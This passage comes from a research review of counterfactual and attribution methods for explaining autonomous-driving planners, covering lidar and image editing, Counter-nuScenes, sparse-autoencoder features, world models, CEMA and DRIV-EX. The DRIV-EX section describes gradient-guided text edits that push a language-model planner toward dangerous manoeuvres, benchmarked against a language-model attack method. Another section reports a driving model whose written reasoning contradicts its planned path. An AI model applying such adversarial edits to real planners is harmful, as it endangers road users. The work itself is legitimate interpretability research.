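Several recent generators offer the kind of control a counterfactual search would need. *La La LiDAR* (2025) builds a scan from a diagram of a scene's objects and their spatial relations, so a user can add, swap or remove an object by editing the diagram. *LaGen* (2025) generates a sequence one sweep at a time and lets the user move or remove a vehicle partway through. In its examples, a moved vehicle hides the correct part of the scene, and the road reappears where a removed one stood. *DriveLiDAR4D* (2025) also generates sequences, with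 control over both objects and background. *OmniLiDAR* (2026) is intended to cover different kinds of weather, sensor and vehicle with one generator.

Nobody appears to have used any of these generators to explain a driving decision. Their developers mostly want training and test data for perception software. Buburuzan and colleagues call their edited scenes "counterfactuals" but tested them on a detector, not on a model that plans a path. Combining such a generator with Remman and Lekkas's search would also be slow. MObI takes 50 steps per edit, so 10,000 candidates would take 500,000 steps.

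Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, come closest to building a counterfactual for lidar, although they choose one edit instead of searching for the smallest edit that changes the model's output. They remove a pedestrian from recorded scenes and compare the paths that six driving models plan with and without the pedestrian. Only one of the six, DiffusionDriveV2, uses lidar. For this model, they paint the pedestrian out of the camera image and delete the lidar points inside the pedestrian's 3D bounding box.

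The paper doesn't describe filling in the background of the lidar scan after the person is removed. Without her, the beams that hit her would have continued to the road or a wall, so deleting her points leaves a gap that a real scan of the empty street would rarely contain. An independent detector no longer found her in most of the edited images, but it was not run on the edited scans.

How much the gap matters depends on the system. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tests a car whose lidar software discards points on the ground, groups the rest into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. With software like this, deleting a pedestrian's points should remove the pedestrian's box, and the gap would make little difference. A trained network such as DiffusionDriveV2 may also have learned to respond to missing points, so a change in its planned path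 could come partly from the gap.

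## What does editing a scene reveal when the model plans a path?

A path-planning model has no boundary like the one between "stop" and "go", so a counterfactual search can't end as soon as the output changes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* (2021) points out that a search that ends there tends to return an input too similar to the original to explain anything. An engineer can either specify how much the new path must differ from the original path, or edit the scene and measure how far the path moves.

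### Setting a target for a path

*ComplAI* (2022) sets the target as a band around the original prediction. The nearest counterfactual is the input *x*′ closest to the query *x* for which

*f*(*x*′) < *f*(*x*) − *λσ* or *f*(*x*′) > *f*(*x*) + *λσ*

*σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity the model predicts, and *λ* is a tolerance the user chooses. In the paper's example, a model predicts a house price of $10,000, *σ* is $10 and *λ* is 100, so only a price below $9,000 or above $11,000 counts as different. The user can also set separate lower and upper limits, or accept only higher values.

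Choosing a direction of change matters even more for a path. Suppose a car plans to travel 30 metres in the next three seconds. If the target is any path that ends at least five metres from the original endpoint, stopping short, speeding up and swerving out of the lane all qualify, though their explanations would be quite different. An engineer who wants to know why the car was going so slowly needs a one-sided target, such as a path of at least 35 metres. The ranges that Remman and Lekkas set for their robot's two speeds are targets of this kind.

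A car's new path may only just reach the target, just as the robot could satisfy "reverse" while barely moving. Sorting paths into classes such as "stops" and "drives on" doesn't prevent this. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) notes that such bins give the search no guidance within each interval. If "stops" covers every path shorter than ten metres, a path of 9.9 metres counts the same as one of zero.

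*Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* avoids a threshold by maximizing the change in output while minimizing the change in input. These aims conflict, so someone still has to decide how much extra change in input to accept for a larger change in output.

An engineer who chooses the edit in advance doesn't need a threshold for how far the path must move to count as a different decision. They can remove a pedestrian from the image, run the model again and measure how far the path moves. This shows how that object affects the path, whereas a counterfactual search finds the smallest change that would have altered the decision. The engineer can always say what was edited, but the result is a score for one object, which makes the method a form of attribution. It doesn't show whether a smaller change, such as moving the pedestrian half a metre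 back, would have had the same effect.

### Counter-nuScenes

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) built a collection called Counter-nuScenes by removing every object they could detect, one at a time, from 210 street scenes. They tested Alpamayo 1, an openly available NVIDIA driving model with about 10 billion parameters. Its language model takes in camera images and the car's recent positions and writes a short reason for what the car should do. A separate part, the action expert, plans the path by turning random noise into driving actions (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026). It does this through repeated small updates, and a simple model of vehicle motion converts the actions into positions (*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, 2026). Because the noise differs between runs, the same images can lead to different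 paths.

The 210 frames come from the front camera of the nuScenes cars. Panda and colleagues took the frame with the most detected objects from each scene, so the frames are unusually crowded, with 6 to 32 objects each. A segmentation network outlined the objects, and Google's Gemini image editor removed each one and filled in the background. This gave them 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. To isolate the effect of the front view, they replaced the images from all other cameras with zeros and gave the model a single still image.

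For each image, the model generates *K* paths with *T* positions each. Panda and colleagues average the *K* paths position by position and compare the averages, written *p̄* for the original image and *p̄*′ for the edited one:

average deviation (AD) = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*p̄*′ₜ − *p̄*ₜ‖

final deviation (FD) = ‖*p̄*′_T − *p̄*_T‖

If two paths are 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 metres apart at six successive positions, the average deviation is 1 metre and the final deviation is 3 metres. Neither measure records direction, so removing an object that makes the car speed up can get the same score as removing one that makes it brake. Averaging several paths together can also hide a change. If half the paths pass an obstacle on the left and half pass it on the right, the average path runs through the obstacle and may not change when the obstacle is removed.

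| Object removed | Number | Mean AD (m) | Middle half of ADs (m) | Mean FD (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 0.085–0.763 | 1.889 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0.117–1.003 | 1.454 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 0.089–0.703 | 1.419 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 0.071–0.624 | 1.399 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 0.059–0.643 | 1.318 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 0.059–0.565 | 1.022 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.054–0.393 | 0.984 |
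| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0.029–0.316 | 0.759 |
| Other | 66 | 0.403 | 0.130–0.580 | 1.154 |

The differences between classes are small compared with those within them. A quarter of the car removals moved the path by less than 5.4 centimetres, while one moved it by 7.78 metres. The high average for fire hydrants comes from only 17 objects.

Buses had the largest average deviation in their scene in 19.1% of their appearances, and trucks in 16.4%. If ranks were random, each object would come first 6.9% of the time (210 scenes divided by 3,062 objects). People and traffic lights came first slightly more often than this, and cars slightly less. Size may explain part of the result for large vehicles. Objects that ranked first covered 38,706 pixels on average, those that ranked second 13,932, and those below fifth place fewer than 5,000. A bus close ahead should affect the path, but removing it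 also means the editor has to generate more of the picture, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. Traffic lights usually cover few pixels, so size is a less likely explanation for their high average.

Removing a red light changed the planned path more than removing a green one. The mean average deviation was 0.758 metres for red lights and 0.229 metres for green ones, and the final deviations were 2.241 and 0.672 metres. This is consistent with a model that waits at a red light and would drive on without it, but the deviations don't show direction, so they can't confirm that the car drove on. The comparison covers only 119 of the 531 lights because the colour classifier found no clear red or green in the rest.

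### Unstable ranks and sampling noise

Panda and colleagues ran the experiment three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the noise. The ranking of objects changed considerably between runs.

| Share of objects | By AD | By FD |
|---|---|---|
| Top-three objects that stayed in the top three | 39.7% | 39.5% |
| Top-three objects that kept exactly the same rank | 14.6% | 16.0% |
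| All objects that kept exactly the same rank | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| All objects that moved by two places or fewer | 34.1% | 35.2% |

The ranks are not completely random. If 15 objects were ranked at random, an object in the top three would stay there in one more run 20% of the time, and in both of two more runs 4% of the time. An object's best and worst ranks differed by 4.7 places on average, compared with about 7.5 for three random rankings.

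Panda and colleagues conclude that the importance of objects is unstable, and therefore that the model rarely relies on a single object. They suggest that several objects can indicate the same action, so removing one may change little. This may be true, but sampling noise would also change how the objects rank in importance, even if the model always relied on the same pedestrian.

This kind of noise appears to be large on nuScenes. In *BADAS-3.0*, Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026) ran Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of the model, with three seeds on unaltered recordings. Its average error over six sampled paths ranged from 4.10 to 4.46 metres on nuScenes, but only from 1.987 to 1.993 metres on recordings from the NVIDIA cameras it was trained on. These are averages over whole test sets, so the variation in a single scene is probably larger. They measure distance from the driver's actual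 path, not between two planned paths, so they can't simply be subtracted from the Counter-nuScenes results. Goldshmidt and colleagues work for a company that is presenting a competing model.

The same comparison suggests that nuScenes is a poor dataset for studying what Alpamayo relies on. With its usual inputs, Alpamayo-R1 (NVIDIA's original name for Alpamayo 1) had an average error of 4.78 metres there, while assuming that the car keeps its current speed and direction gave an error of 3.71 metres. On NVIDIA's own recordings, the model's error was 2.30 metres, compared with 6.67 metres for the simple assumption.

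Alpamayo 1 normally receives 16 images, four frames from each of four cameras, along with the car's last 16 positions. In Counter-nuScenes, it received one still from one camera. The side views were black, which is unrealistic and may make the model less certain and its paths more varied. The results therefore describe how the model responds to objects when most of its view is missing, which may differ from how it responds on the road.

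Panda and colleagues could have measured the noise by rerunning the unedited images with new seeds and calculating the same deviations. If two runs on an unedited image differed by 0.3 metres, a deviation of 0.35 metres after removing a car would mean very little. The noise can't be that large everywhere, since a quarter of the car removals gave deviations below 5.4 centimetres. It could still be large in scenes where the model is about equally likely to wait or go, which may well include many of the scenes with red lights.

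A second control would measure the effect of the image editor itself. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports one for a model that judges whether a sentence fits a picture. The editor redrew 500 pictures without removing anything. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's answer probabilities shifted by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.096 when the editor removed an object. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the shifts were 0.079 for redrawing and 0.138 for removal. Redrawing alone therefore doesn't fully explain the effect of removal, but it produced a shift more than a third as large without step-by-step reasoning and more than half as large with it.

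In Counter-nuScenes, the best of the model's sampled paths moved closer to the human driver's path in 49.3% of 2,975 object removals. Panda and colleagues see this as a sign that the model isn't simply tracking the objects most critical to safety, but chance could produce a similar figure. If removals moved the path in directions unrelated to the driver's, about half would bring it closer, and 49.3% is within one standard error of 50%. The figure also depends on choosing the best of several paths, an approach Panda and colleagues reject for their own deviation measures because one path can land close by luck.

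They also report that in 70.5% of scenes, the top object's deviation lay more than two standard deviations above the scene's average, and take this as evidence that one object often dominates. But the largest of many values is bound to lie well above the average. For 15 values drawn from an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail like the deviations here, the largest lies on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, close to the average of 2.43 in Counter-nuScenes.

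The averages for whole classes are more reliable than the scores for single objects, as Panda and colleagues acknowledge. Noise largely evens out over hundreds of traffic lights, although it still raises every average because a distance can't be negative. Odd results for single objects deserve less weight, because ranks this unstable would produce some in any model. In one scene, a tennis racket was the most influential object, and elsewhere a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one stepping into the car's path.

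### Edits with a known right answer

Nobody knows how far a planned path should move when a parked car is edited out of a crowded street, so it is hard to judge whether a deviation of 0.3 metres is right or wrong. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) instead added hazards that should clearly change the plan, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. They painted one into each of 66 recorded scenes and checked whether the model's path and written reasoning responded suitably.

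Alpamayo 1.5's path responded to the edit in 15.4% of cases, and its reasoning did in 16.9%. Both responded for the same reason in only 4.6%. In one scene with a cyclist, the model wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without slowing down. A planner that Foutter and colleagues trained to keep its reasoning and actions consistent responded with a suitable path in 31.8% of cases.

These low figures may overstate how often the models would ignore a real fire. Foutter and colleagues note that none of the models were trained on AI-generated images, and they treat the results as a rough signal rather than a measure of driving ability. In addition, Gemini both added the hazards to the images and judged the responses. Still, an unchanged path is more informative here than in Counter-nuScenes, because the expected response is clear.

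### Looking inside the planner

A changed path shows that an edit had an effect, but not how the model processed it. Panda and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations for the original and edited images. Most object removals barely changed the activations at the point where the language model passes its output to the action expert. In 16.9% of cases, the change in activations at this point was below the median, but the change in the path's error was above the median. They call these removals "silent" and infer that the object affects the path through a route that bypasses this point. They also calculate that the action expert amplifies differences more than a hundredfold on average.

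Sampling noise would produce the same pattern, because it can move the path without a matching change in the activations before the action expert. The ratio of path change to activation change also becomes very large when the path change is partly noise and the activation change is near zero. The unedited reruns would help here too.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, study a small planner that receives one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight). It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds, predicts the error of each and selects the path with the lowest predicted error. Because the planner doesn't start from random noise, the same input always gives the same path, so any change after an edit comes from the edited image.

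Just before proposing paths, the planner condenses all its input into 384 numbers. A single number of this kind often responds to several unrelated things, so Gagvani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the 384 numbers as a combination of at most 24 "features" from a set of 384. They hoped each feature would stand for one recognisable thing, such as a red light ahead.

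To find out what the features respond to, Gagvani and colleagues chained three existing models. An object detector lists what is in the image, a vision-language model proposes one edit that suits the scene, and a diffusion editor makes the edit. The edit must come from a short list that covers traffic lights, pedestrians and stop signs. The chain edited 615 of 1,000 scenes.

| Edit | Number |
|---|---|
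| Green light to red | 193 |
| Add a pedestrian | 145 |
| Red light to green | 95 |
| Add a stop sign | 46 |
| Other edits | 136 |

In one example, turning a green light red changed the selected path from driving forward to a complete stop. It also strongly changed a few features. In another example, adding a stop sign shortened the path.

Gagvani and colleagues then tested whether the features that respond to an edit also control the driving. For each feature, they measured how much it changed when an edit gave the car a reason to stop. They also increased the feature directly, without editing the image, and measured how much more the planner braked. If a feature represents "red light" and the planner uses it to stop, both numbers should be positive. The two numbers had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so one accounts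 for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

Some features reliably control braking. Increasing feature 137, for example, made the planner brake more in all 64 scenes in which Gagvani and colleagues tested it. But because the correlation is weak, a feature's response to a red light is only weak evidence that it makes the car stop. Researchers would need to test each feature separately before offering an explanation such as "the car stopped because its red-light feature became active."

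To measure how much the planner's features depend on the image, 9,000 images were each run through it with three route instructions and two versions of the car's past motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining 67% came from the route instruction and the past motion. For this planner, "if the car had been moving more slowly" may therefore often be a better counterfactual than any change to the street, and editing the image can't reveal it.

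Imperfect edits also affected these results. In one case, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. Gagvani and colleagues also count as failures some visible edits that hardly changed the path, such as a clear stop sign that shortened it only slightly. When the goal is to explain the planner, this may be a finding rather than a failure, since it could mean that the planner responds too weakly to stop signs.

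### What a single frame leaves out

Answering a question about movement, such as "would the car have braked if the pedestrian had been walking more slowly?", requires changing someone's movement across a whole recording, not just editing a single frame. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) describes a tool that can make such changes. The tool first describes what a road user did, for example "slow down, change from the middle lane to the left lane, turn left". If someone asks for that vehicle to speed up, the tool replaces only "slow down" and passes the new description to a simulator, which calculates matching paths for the road users. The tool doesn't explain driving decisions, but an engineer could run a driving model on both versions of a recording and compare the results.

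Even a simple removal is harder when the model takes several frames. Alpamayo takes four from each camera, a tenth of a second apart. If an engineer removes a pedestrian from only the latest frame, the planned path could change because she is absent or because she vanished between frames, which a real pedestrian couldn't do.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed objects mentioned in the reasoning of three models, Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA. They removed each object from every frame and every camera in which it appeared. For Alpamayo 1.5, removing 157 objects took 1,332 masks, or between eight and nine per object. They chose an editor that also removes shadows, reflections and glare, and they discarded scenes in which traces remained, such as the red glow of a deleted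 car's tail lights.

Manalu and colleagues also controlled their comparison better than Counter-nuScenes did. They gave the models all their usual cameras and used the same seed for each edited run as for the original run. To put the shifts in scale, they blanked out every camera, which moved the paths of the two Alpamayo models by about 3.3 metres on average.

After an object was removed, the models' new reasoning never mentioned it as if it were still there, but the path didn't always follow the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to "nudge right" around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its reasoning changed to nudging left for another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. Such mismatches also occur without any edit. When Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning gave a direction, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, so the path has to be measured directly.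 For the removals, Manalu and colleagues report inspected examples rather than average shifts, so their study can't replace the class averages from Counter-nuScenes.

The chosen editor also works on one image at a time, so the background it generates behind a removed truck may differ slightly from frame to frame. Raters judged the editors on realism, how completely they removed the object and its traces, and whether they left the rest of the image intact, but weren't asked about consistency between successive frames.

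The car's own past motion is harder to correct. If the car has been braking for a pedestrian for the last second, removing her from every image leaves the braking in the record of past positions that the model also receives. The edited images show an empty street, but the model may still plan to slow down because of the recorded braking. Manalu et al. and Gagvani et al. both keep the past motion fixed, which isolates the effect of the images but can underestimate the pedestrian's effect on the plan. A consistent counterfactual would also need the positions the car would have had if she had never been there, which no recording contains.

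If a model has a longer memory, an engineer would have to remove the pedestrian from every earlier frame that still influences that memory. Manalu and colleagues describe one such model, ORION, which combines camera views from earlier moments before it plans.

Editing a recording also reveals only the first path the model plans. If the edit makes the car drive on, its next images should come from further down the road, but the recording contains only what the camera saw from the car that braked. The later steps matter because behaviour can change after the first one. Remman and Lekkas's robot first moved towards the boxes, as predicted, and then drove around them.

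## Can a simulator or a description of the scene carry the counterfactual instead?

A driving simulator can show what happens after the first decision, because it keeps producing new images and lidar scans as the car moves. It also lets an engineer specify a change in ordinary terms, such as "the cyclist is ten metres further away", and the rendering program generates the pixels. A list of objects or a written description contains no pixels. In each case, the search is again over a few named quantities, which is why the method worked for loan applications.

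### Simulated crashes in a table

Wahbi, Mansy and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Explaining Accident Scenarios for Self-Driving Cars*, reduced simulated crashes to rows of a table. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to simulate a car driving towards stationary objects and three cars driving towards the same intersection. The columns recorded whether a car's brakes and obstacle detector worked, the detector's range and "hit radius" (the width of its view), and, for crashes with stationary objects, the type of object.

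They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from a row whether there would be an accident. DiCE, the tool that had returned noisy scans for Remman and Lekkas's robot, then searched for changes to a row that would make the forest classify it as "no accident". Finally, a program described the result in English.

In one run, the car hit a trash container because its brakes had failed, although its detector was working and had a range of 60 metres. DiCE's counterfactual repaired the brakes but also cut the range to 33 metres. Cutting the range is pointless at best, since it gives the car less warning, but the English version presented the shorter range as part of what would have prevented the crash.

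The paper's distance formula adds up the raw differences in each column, so the brakes contribute 1 to the distance and the range contributes 27. To check whether a counterfactual is the nearest one, Wahbi and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour search to find a stored no-accident case for comparison. The trash-container counterfactual was farther from the crash than the stored case was, and they concede that changing only the brakes might have been nearer. A three-car counterfactual was nearer than its stored case, but that doesn't show that nothing nearer exists. It also used a hit radius of 1.1 degrees, although the paper lists only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 as settings for the three-car simulations.

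Wahbi and colleagues scored plausibility with hand-written rules, and the trash-container counterfactual scored 100%. They did not rerun CARLA with the new settings, which would have shown whether the cars still crashed.

### A different decision or a different outcome

The random forest predicts whether the car crashes, so its counterfactuals show what would have changed the outcome, which is something crash investigators often ask. The counterfactuals do not show what would have changed the car's decision.

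According to the program's own account of the trash-container crash, the detector gave the car enough time to react, but the car couldn't stop. Working brakes would have changed the outcome without changing the decision. A different decision may also leave the outcome unchanged, since a car that decides to brake slightly earlier may still hit the pedestrian.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving vehicle as a case that calls for explanation. An engineer might ask what would have made the software brake for her. An investigator who asks what would have saved her life also has to consider factors outside the software, such as road lighting.

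Some methods change the decision to study the outcome. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022) replaces a planner's chosen manoeuvre with another and reports the effects. In one simulated scenario, the alternative could lead to a collision.

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish reproducing a failure from avoiding it. They study a neural network that steers a simulated car along a track with obstacles. A *sufficient* explanation is a set of obstacles that causes the same crash on an otherwise empty track. A *necessary* explanation is a set whose removal from the full track prevents that crash. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset has the same effect.

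In their example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 has the same effect. Removing 1 and 3 together prevents it, although those two alone wouldn't cause it. The crossing with both a red light and a pedestrian has the same problem.

"Prevents" here means only that the car no longer fails in the same way, and Yaacov and colleagues count a crash into a different obstacle as a different failure. A necessary explanation could therefore name obstacles whose removal causes the car to hit a different one.

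The method needs a simulator but no access to the network. Because 20 obstacles can be present or absent in more than a million combinations, Yaacov and colleagues use an approximate search to estimate each obstacle's responsibility for the failure. They report that their explanations led to successful ways of avoiding the failure more often, and in less computing time, than those from earlier methods that don't use causal reasoning.

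### Replaying a real drive

An engineer can rerun a simulated crash as often as needed, but not a real one. A driving world model, a network that predicts what the car's camera will record next, might be able to generate alternative versions of a real crash. Engineers usually give the model the beginning of a recording and a different action, such as braking earlier, and let it generate the rest.

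*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* argues that a world model given only the beginning of a recording does not make a true counterfactual prediction. Suppose a red car comes out of a side street later in the recording. The model has no information about that car, so it may generate a convincing video of an empty junction. The video shows what could happen after such a beginning rather than what would have happened that day.

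A true counterfactual prediction requires three steps. The first, called abduction, uses the whole recording to infer what the world was like, including the red car waiting out of sight. The second replaces the car's action, and the third predicts the result in the inferred world. In symbols, the usual procedure draws a video *Y* from

*p*(*Y* | *H*, *a*′)

where *H* is the beginning of the recording and *a*′ is the alternative action. The true counterfactual comes from

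*p*(*Y*ₐ′ | *H*, *F*⁺)

where *Y*ₐ′ is the video that would have followed from *a*′, and *F*⁺ is the rest of the recording.

Nobody can film what would have happened on a real drive under a different action, so the researchers built 186 test cases in CARLA. They ran each case once with the original action and twice with the alternative action, both with and without the event, such as the red car's appearance. The world models received 1.5 seconds of video and predicted the next second. A score of 0 means the prediction matches the video without the event, 1 means it matches the true counterfactual, and 0.5 means it is equally similar to both.

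| Score | Vista | DrivingWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure, all cases | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Usual procedure, car emerges from a side street | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Using the rest of the recording, all cases | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Using the rest of the recording, car emerges from a side street | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Both models, which have quite different designs, tended to leave out the event or put the vehicle in the wrong place. To get the higher scores, the researchers estimated the distance to every visible surface in the rest of the recording. They redrew these surfaces from the position where the camera would have been, and the world model filled in only the parts that the recording didn't show.

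The score does not reliably detect when a video shows the wrong street. When the researchers took the surfaces from a different case with a similar event, the models still scored 0.62 and 0.64. A separate measure of image difference did detect the substitution. The low scores for the usual procedure may also be partly due to the simulator, because neither model was trained on CARLA's images.

Other road users in the test follow fixed scripts, which is reasonable for one second but not for much longer. In the paper's example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down keeps walking in the generated video. The paper therefore says that uses such as deciding liability would need road users who react. The test also covers only a front camera, so it doesn't show whether a world model could produce matching lidar scans.

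World models could extend the edited recordings from the previous section by generating the images the car would have recorded next, but they don't explain why a driving model made a decision.

### Simulating a planner's alternatives

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) use simulation to explain the decision itself. Their method, CEMA, explains the decisions of IGP2, a modular planner that predicts where other vehicles are heading and then searches for a good sequence of manoeuvres.

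In one scenario, another vehicle moves in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. To explain the lane change, CEMA goes back to a moment before it happened and simulates 100 ways the scene could have continued. The other vehicles may head for different destinations each time, and the car changes lanes in only some of the simulations.

CEMA compares these simulations in two ways. To find the purpose of the lane change, it calculates the average travel time, acceleration and other rewards with and without the lane change, and reports the largest difference. To find the causes, it describes the other vehicles with yes/no features, such as "slower than the car" or "decelerating", and fits a logistic regression that predicts from these features whether the car changes lanes. The features with the largest weights become the explanation.

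For this scenario, CEMA explained that changing lanes would shorten the journey because the vehicle in front would be slower than the car. CEMA can also answer "what if" questions. In another scenario, the car entered a junction without giving way because an approaching vehicle had stopped to turn left. When asked what would have happened if that vehicle had gone straight, CEMA answered that the car would have slowed down and given way.

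This approach needs a model of how other drivers might behave, but it doesn't need a measure of distance between two traffic scenes because it doesn't look for the nearest counterfactual. The weights are harder to interpret when features occur together. A vehicle that decelerates usually becomes slower than the automated car, so the regression has little basis for dividing the weight between deceleration and lower speed.

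CEMA's explanations agreed with those that IGP2's developers had written for four scenarios. The main causes it identified stayed the same when Gyevnar and colleagues increased the lane-change scenario to 20 vehicles, which raised the number of features to 180. CEMA also identified the causes correctly with far fewer than 100 simulations.

In a user study, 54 people watched animations of the scenarios and wrote their own explanations. Another 200 people then rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3, and the human ones scored 0.16 lower, but the difference was not significant. When the survey didn't mark which explanations came from CEMA, the human ones scored significantly lower, by 0.22.

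Half of the 200 participants answered questions about their trust in automated vehicles before rating the explanations, and the other half answered afterwards. The second group reported slightly more trust, an increase of 0.11 points from an average of 1.53. Since they had seen both kinds of explanation, the increase can't be credited to CEMA alone, although people who rated CEMA's explanations more highly also reported more trust. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that trust remained low, and some participants said they would prefer a more cautious car.

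The study measured whether people liked and trusted the explanations. Unlike the OCTET study, it didn't test whether they could predict the system's next decision, so it offers little evidence that they understood the planner better.

### Changing the words a planner reads

Some recent planners are language models that receive the scene as text. LC-LLM, for example, takes the type, position and speed of each vehicle on a motorway, then predicts a lane change and a path. *DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) searches for small changes to this text that would alter the decision.

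A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can change by tiny amounts even though words can't. DRIV-EX adjusts the embeddings with the same kind of gradient search that Wachter and colleagues used for tables. Converting the adjusted embeddings directly back into words often produces nonsense, so DRIV-EX uses them only to guide a general language model as it rewrites the description. Further terms keep the new text close to the original, and only the variable parts of the description, such as speeds and vehicle types, may change.

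Cardiel and colleagues took scenes in which the planner chose a safe manoeuvre and looked for changes that would make it choose a dangerous one. They counted a counterfactual as successful if it changed the decision, kept the descriptions' fixed format and stayed close to the original in meaning.

| Language model used in the planner | DRIV-EX | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 61.3% | 58.7% |
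| Mistral | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.4% | 30.0% |

The percentages for Llama 3 are consistent with a set of 75 scenes. If so, DRIV-EX beat the runner-up on that model by two scenes. But the runner-up, a method from research on attacking language models, used about five times as much computation.

The results also show that using text doesn't by itself prevent the failure seen with images. PEZ, a gradient method without the rewriting step, changed the Llama 3 planner's decision in 97.3% of scenes, but only 45.3% of its counterfactuals met all three conditions. The others that changed the decision did so without giving a usable reason, like invisible noise in a camera image. DRIV-EX uses a general language model to keep the text plausible, as an image generator does for pictures.

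To test whether DRIV-EX finds what a planner relies on, Cardiel and colleagues trained one planner to base lane changes partly on whether its own vehicle was a car or a truck. DRIV-EX changed the vehicle type in 17 of 19 successful counterfactuals, but changed other words only 8.0% of the time. For a planner trained to rely on the last digit of other vehicles' speeds, it changed that digit 52.9% of the time and other words 5.3% of the time.

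Cardiel and colleagues then examined a planner without planted flaws. In more than half of the 33 counterfactuals that changed "keep lane" into a dangerous move to the right, DRIV-EX had increased the rightward speed in the description. They call this a shortcut that takes priority over safety in the planner's decisions. The shortcut is understandable, because the planner learned from recordings of human drivers, and a vehicle already drifting to the right is often changing lanes.

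DRIV-EX retrained the planner without sideways speed and acceleration to see whether it would become safer. Collisions fell only from 753 to 736, or 3.1% of cases both times, and retraining could easily produce a difference that small by chance. Removing all speeds and accelerations lowered collisions to 631 but nearly doubled the error in the predicted distance along the road. DRIV-EX therefore identified inputs that influence the planner's decisions, but the evidence that they were an important cause of collisions is weak.

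DRIV-EX also requires the new text to contain the same number of words or word parts as the original. Its search can therefore make a vehicle slower or move it further away, but can't delete it from the scene.

### A cyclist who wasn't there

Suppose a modular car brakes because its perception system has reported a cyclist 12 metres ahead, when there is only a van with a picture of a cyclist on its back doors. If the cyclist had not been on the object list, the car would have driven on. This counterfactual is true of the planner, and it is useful because it shows that the planner responded sensibly to a false report and that the fault lies in perception. But, as with the debris that did not exist, it doesn't explain the false report. For that, an engineer would need to find out whether the car would still have braked behind a plain van.

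CEMA wouldn't answer that question either. In its tests, the planner was given the true position and speed of every vehicle, so it could not receive a false report. If someone entered the cyclist into the simulation as a real road user, CEMA could correctly identify the cyclist as the cause of the braking without explaining the mistake.

With an end-to-end driving model, a scene description can't reliably support even a counterfactual about the planner. LC-LLM reads the text that DRIV-EX edits, so a change in its decision is the model's own response to the edit. An end-to-end model that receives camera images has no entry for a cyclist to delete. An engineer could run a separate object detector to produce a list, but the detector might report a cyclist while the driving model was braking for a shadow.

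*From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the risk of explaining one system with another. The researchers recorded a driving instructor in London, labelled what was in the videos, and trained a tree-based model to predict from such labels whether the vehicle would stop, move or change lanes. The tree shows which changes to the labels would have changed its prediction, and people found its explanations of stopping and moving more plausible than those of lane changes. But these explanations describe the tree, so even a plausible one need not match the instructor's reasons. The same would hold if a neural network had been driving.

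A description can also leave out the cause. Wahbi and colleagues' table has no column for the car's speed, so searching it could not show that the car should have been driving more slowly. For an end-to-end model, the missing entry might be a reflection or an unusual texture that nobody thought to list.

One remedy, which Samadi and colleagues also used, is to test each proposed change on the driving model itself. The engineer recreates the street in a simulator, removes the cyclist or repaints the van, and gives the rendered images to the model. Before making any changes, the engineer should check that the model also brakes in the unedited copy. If it doesn't, the copy lacks whatever made the car brake, and changing it can't explain the real stop.

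## How does attribution over raw camera and lidar data work, and what has it shown?

Attribution scores the pixels and laser measurements that the driving model receives, so nobody has to list the possible causes beforehand, as they would for a table or written description of the scene. There are three common ways to calculate the scores.

### Gradients, paths and masks

The simplest score is the gradient:

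*sᵢ* = ∂*F*(*x*) / ∂*xᵢ*

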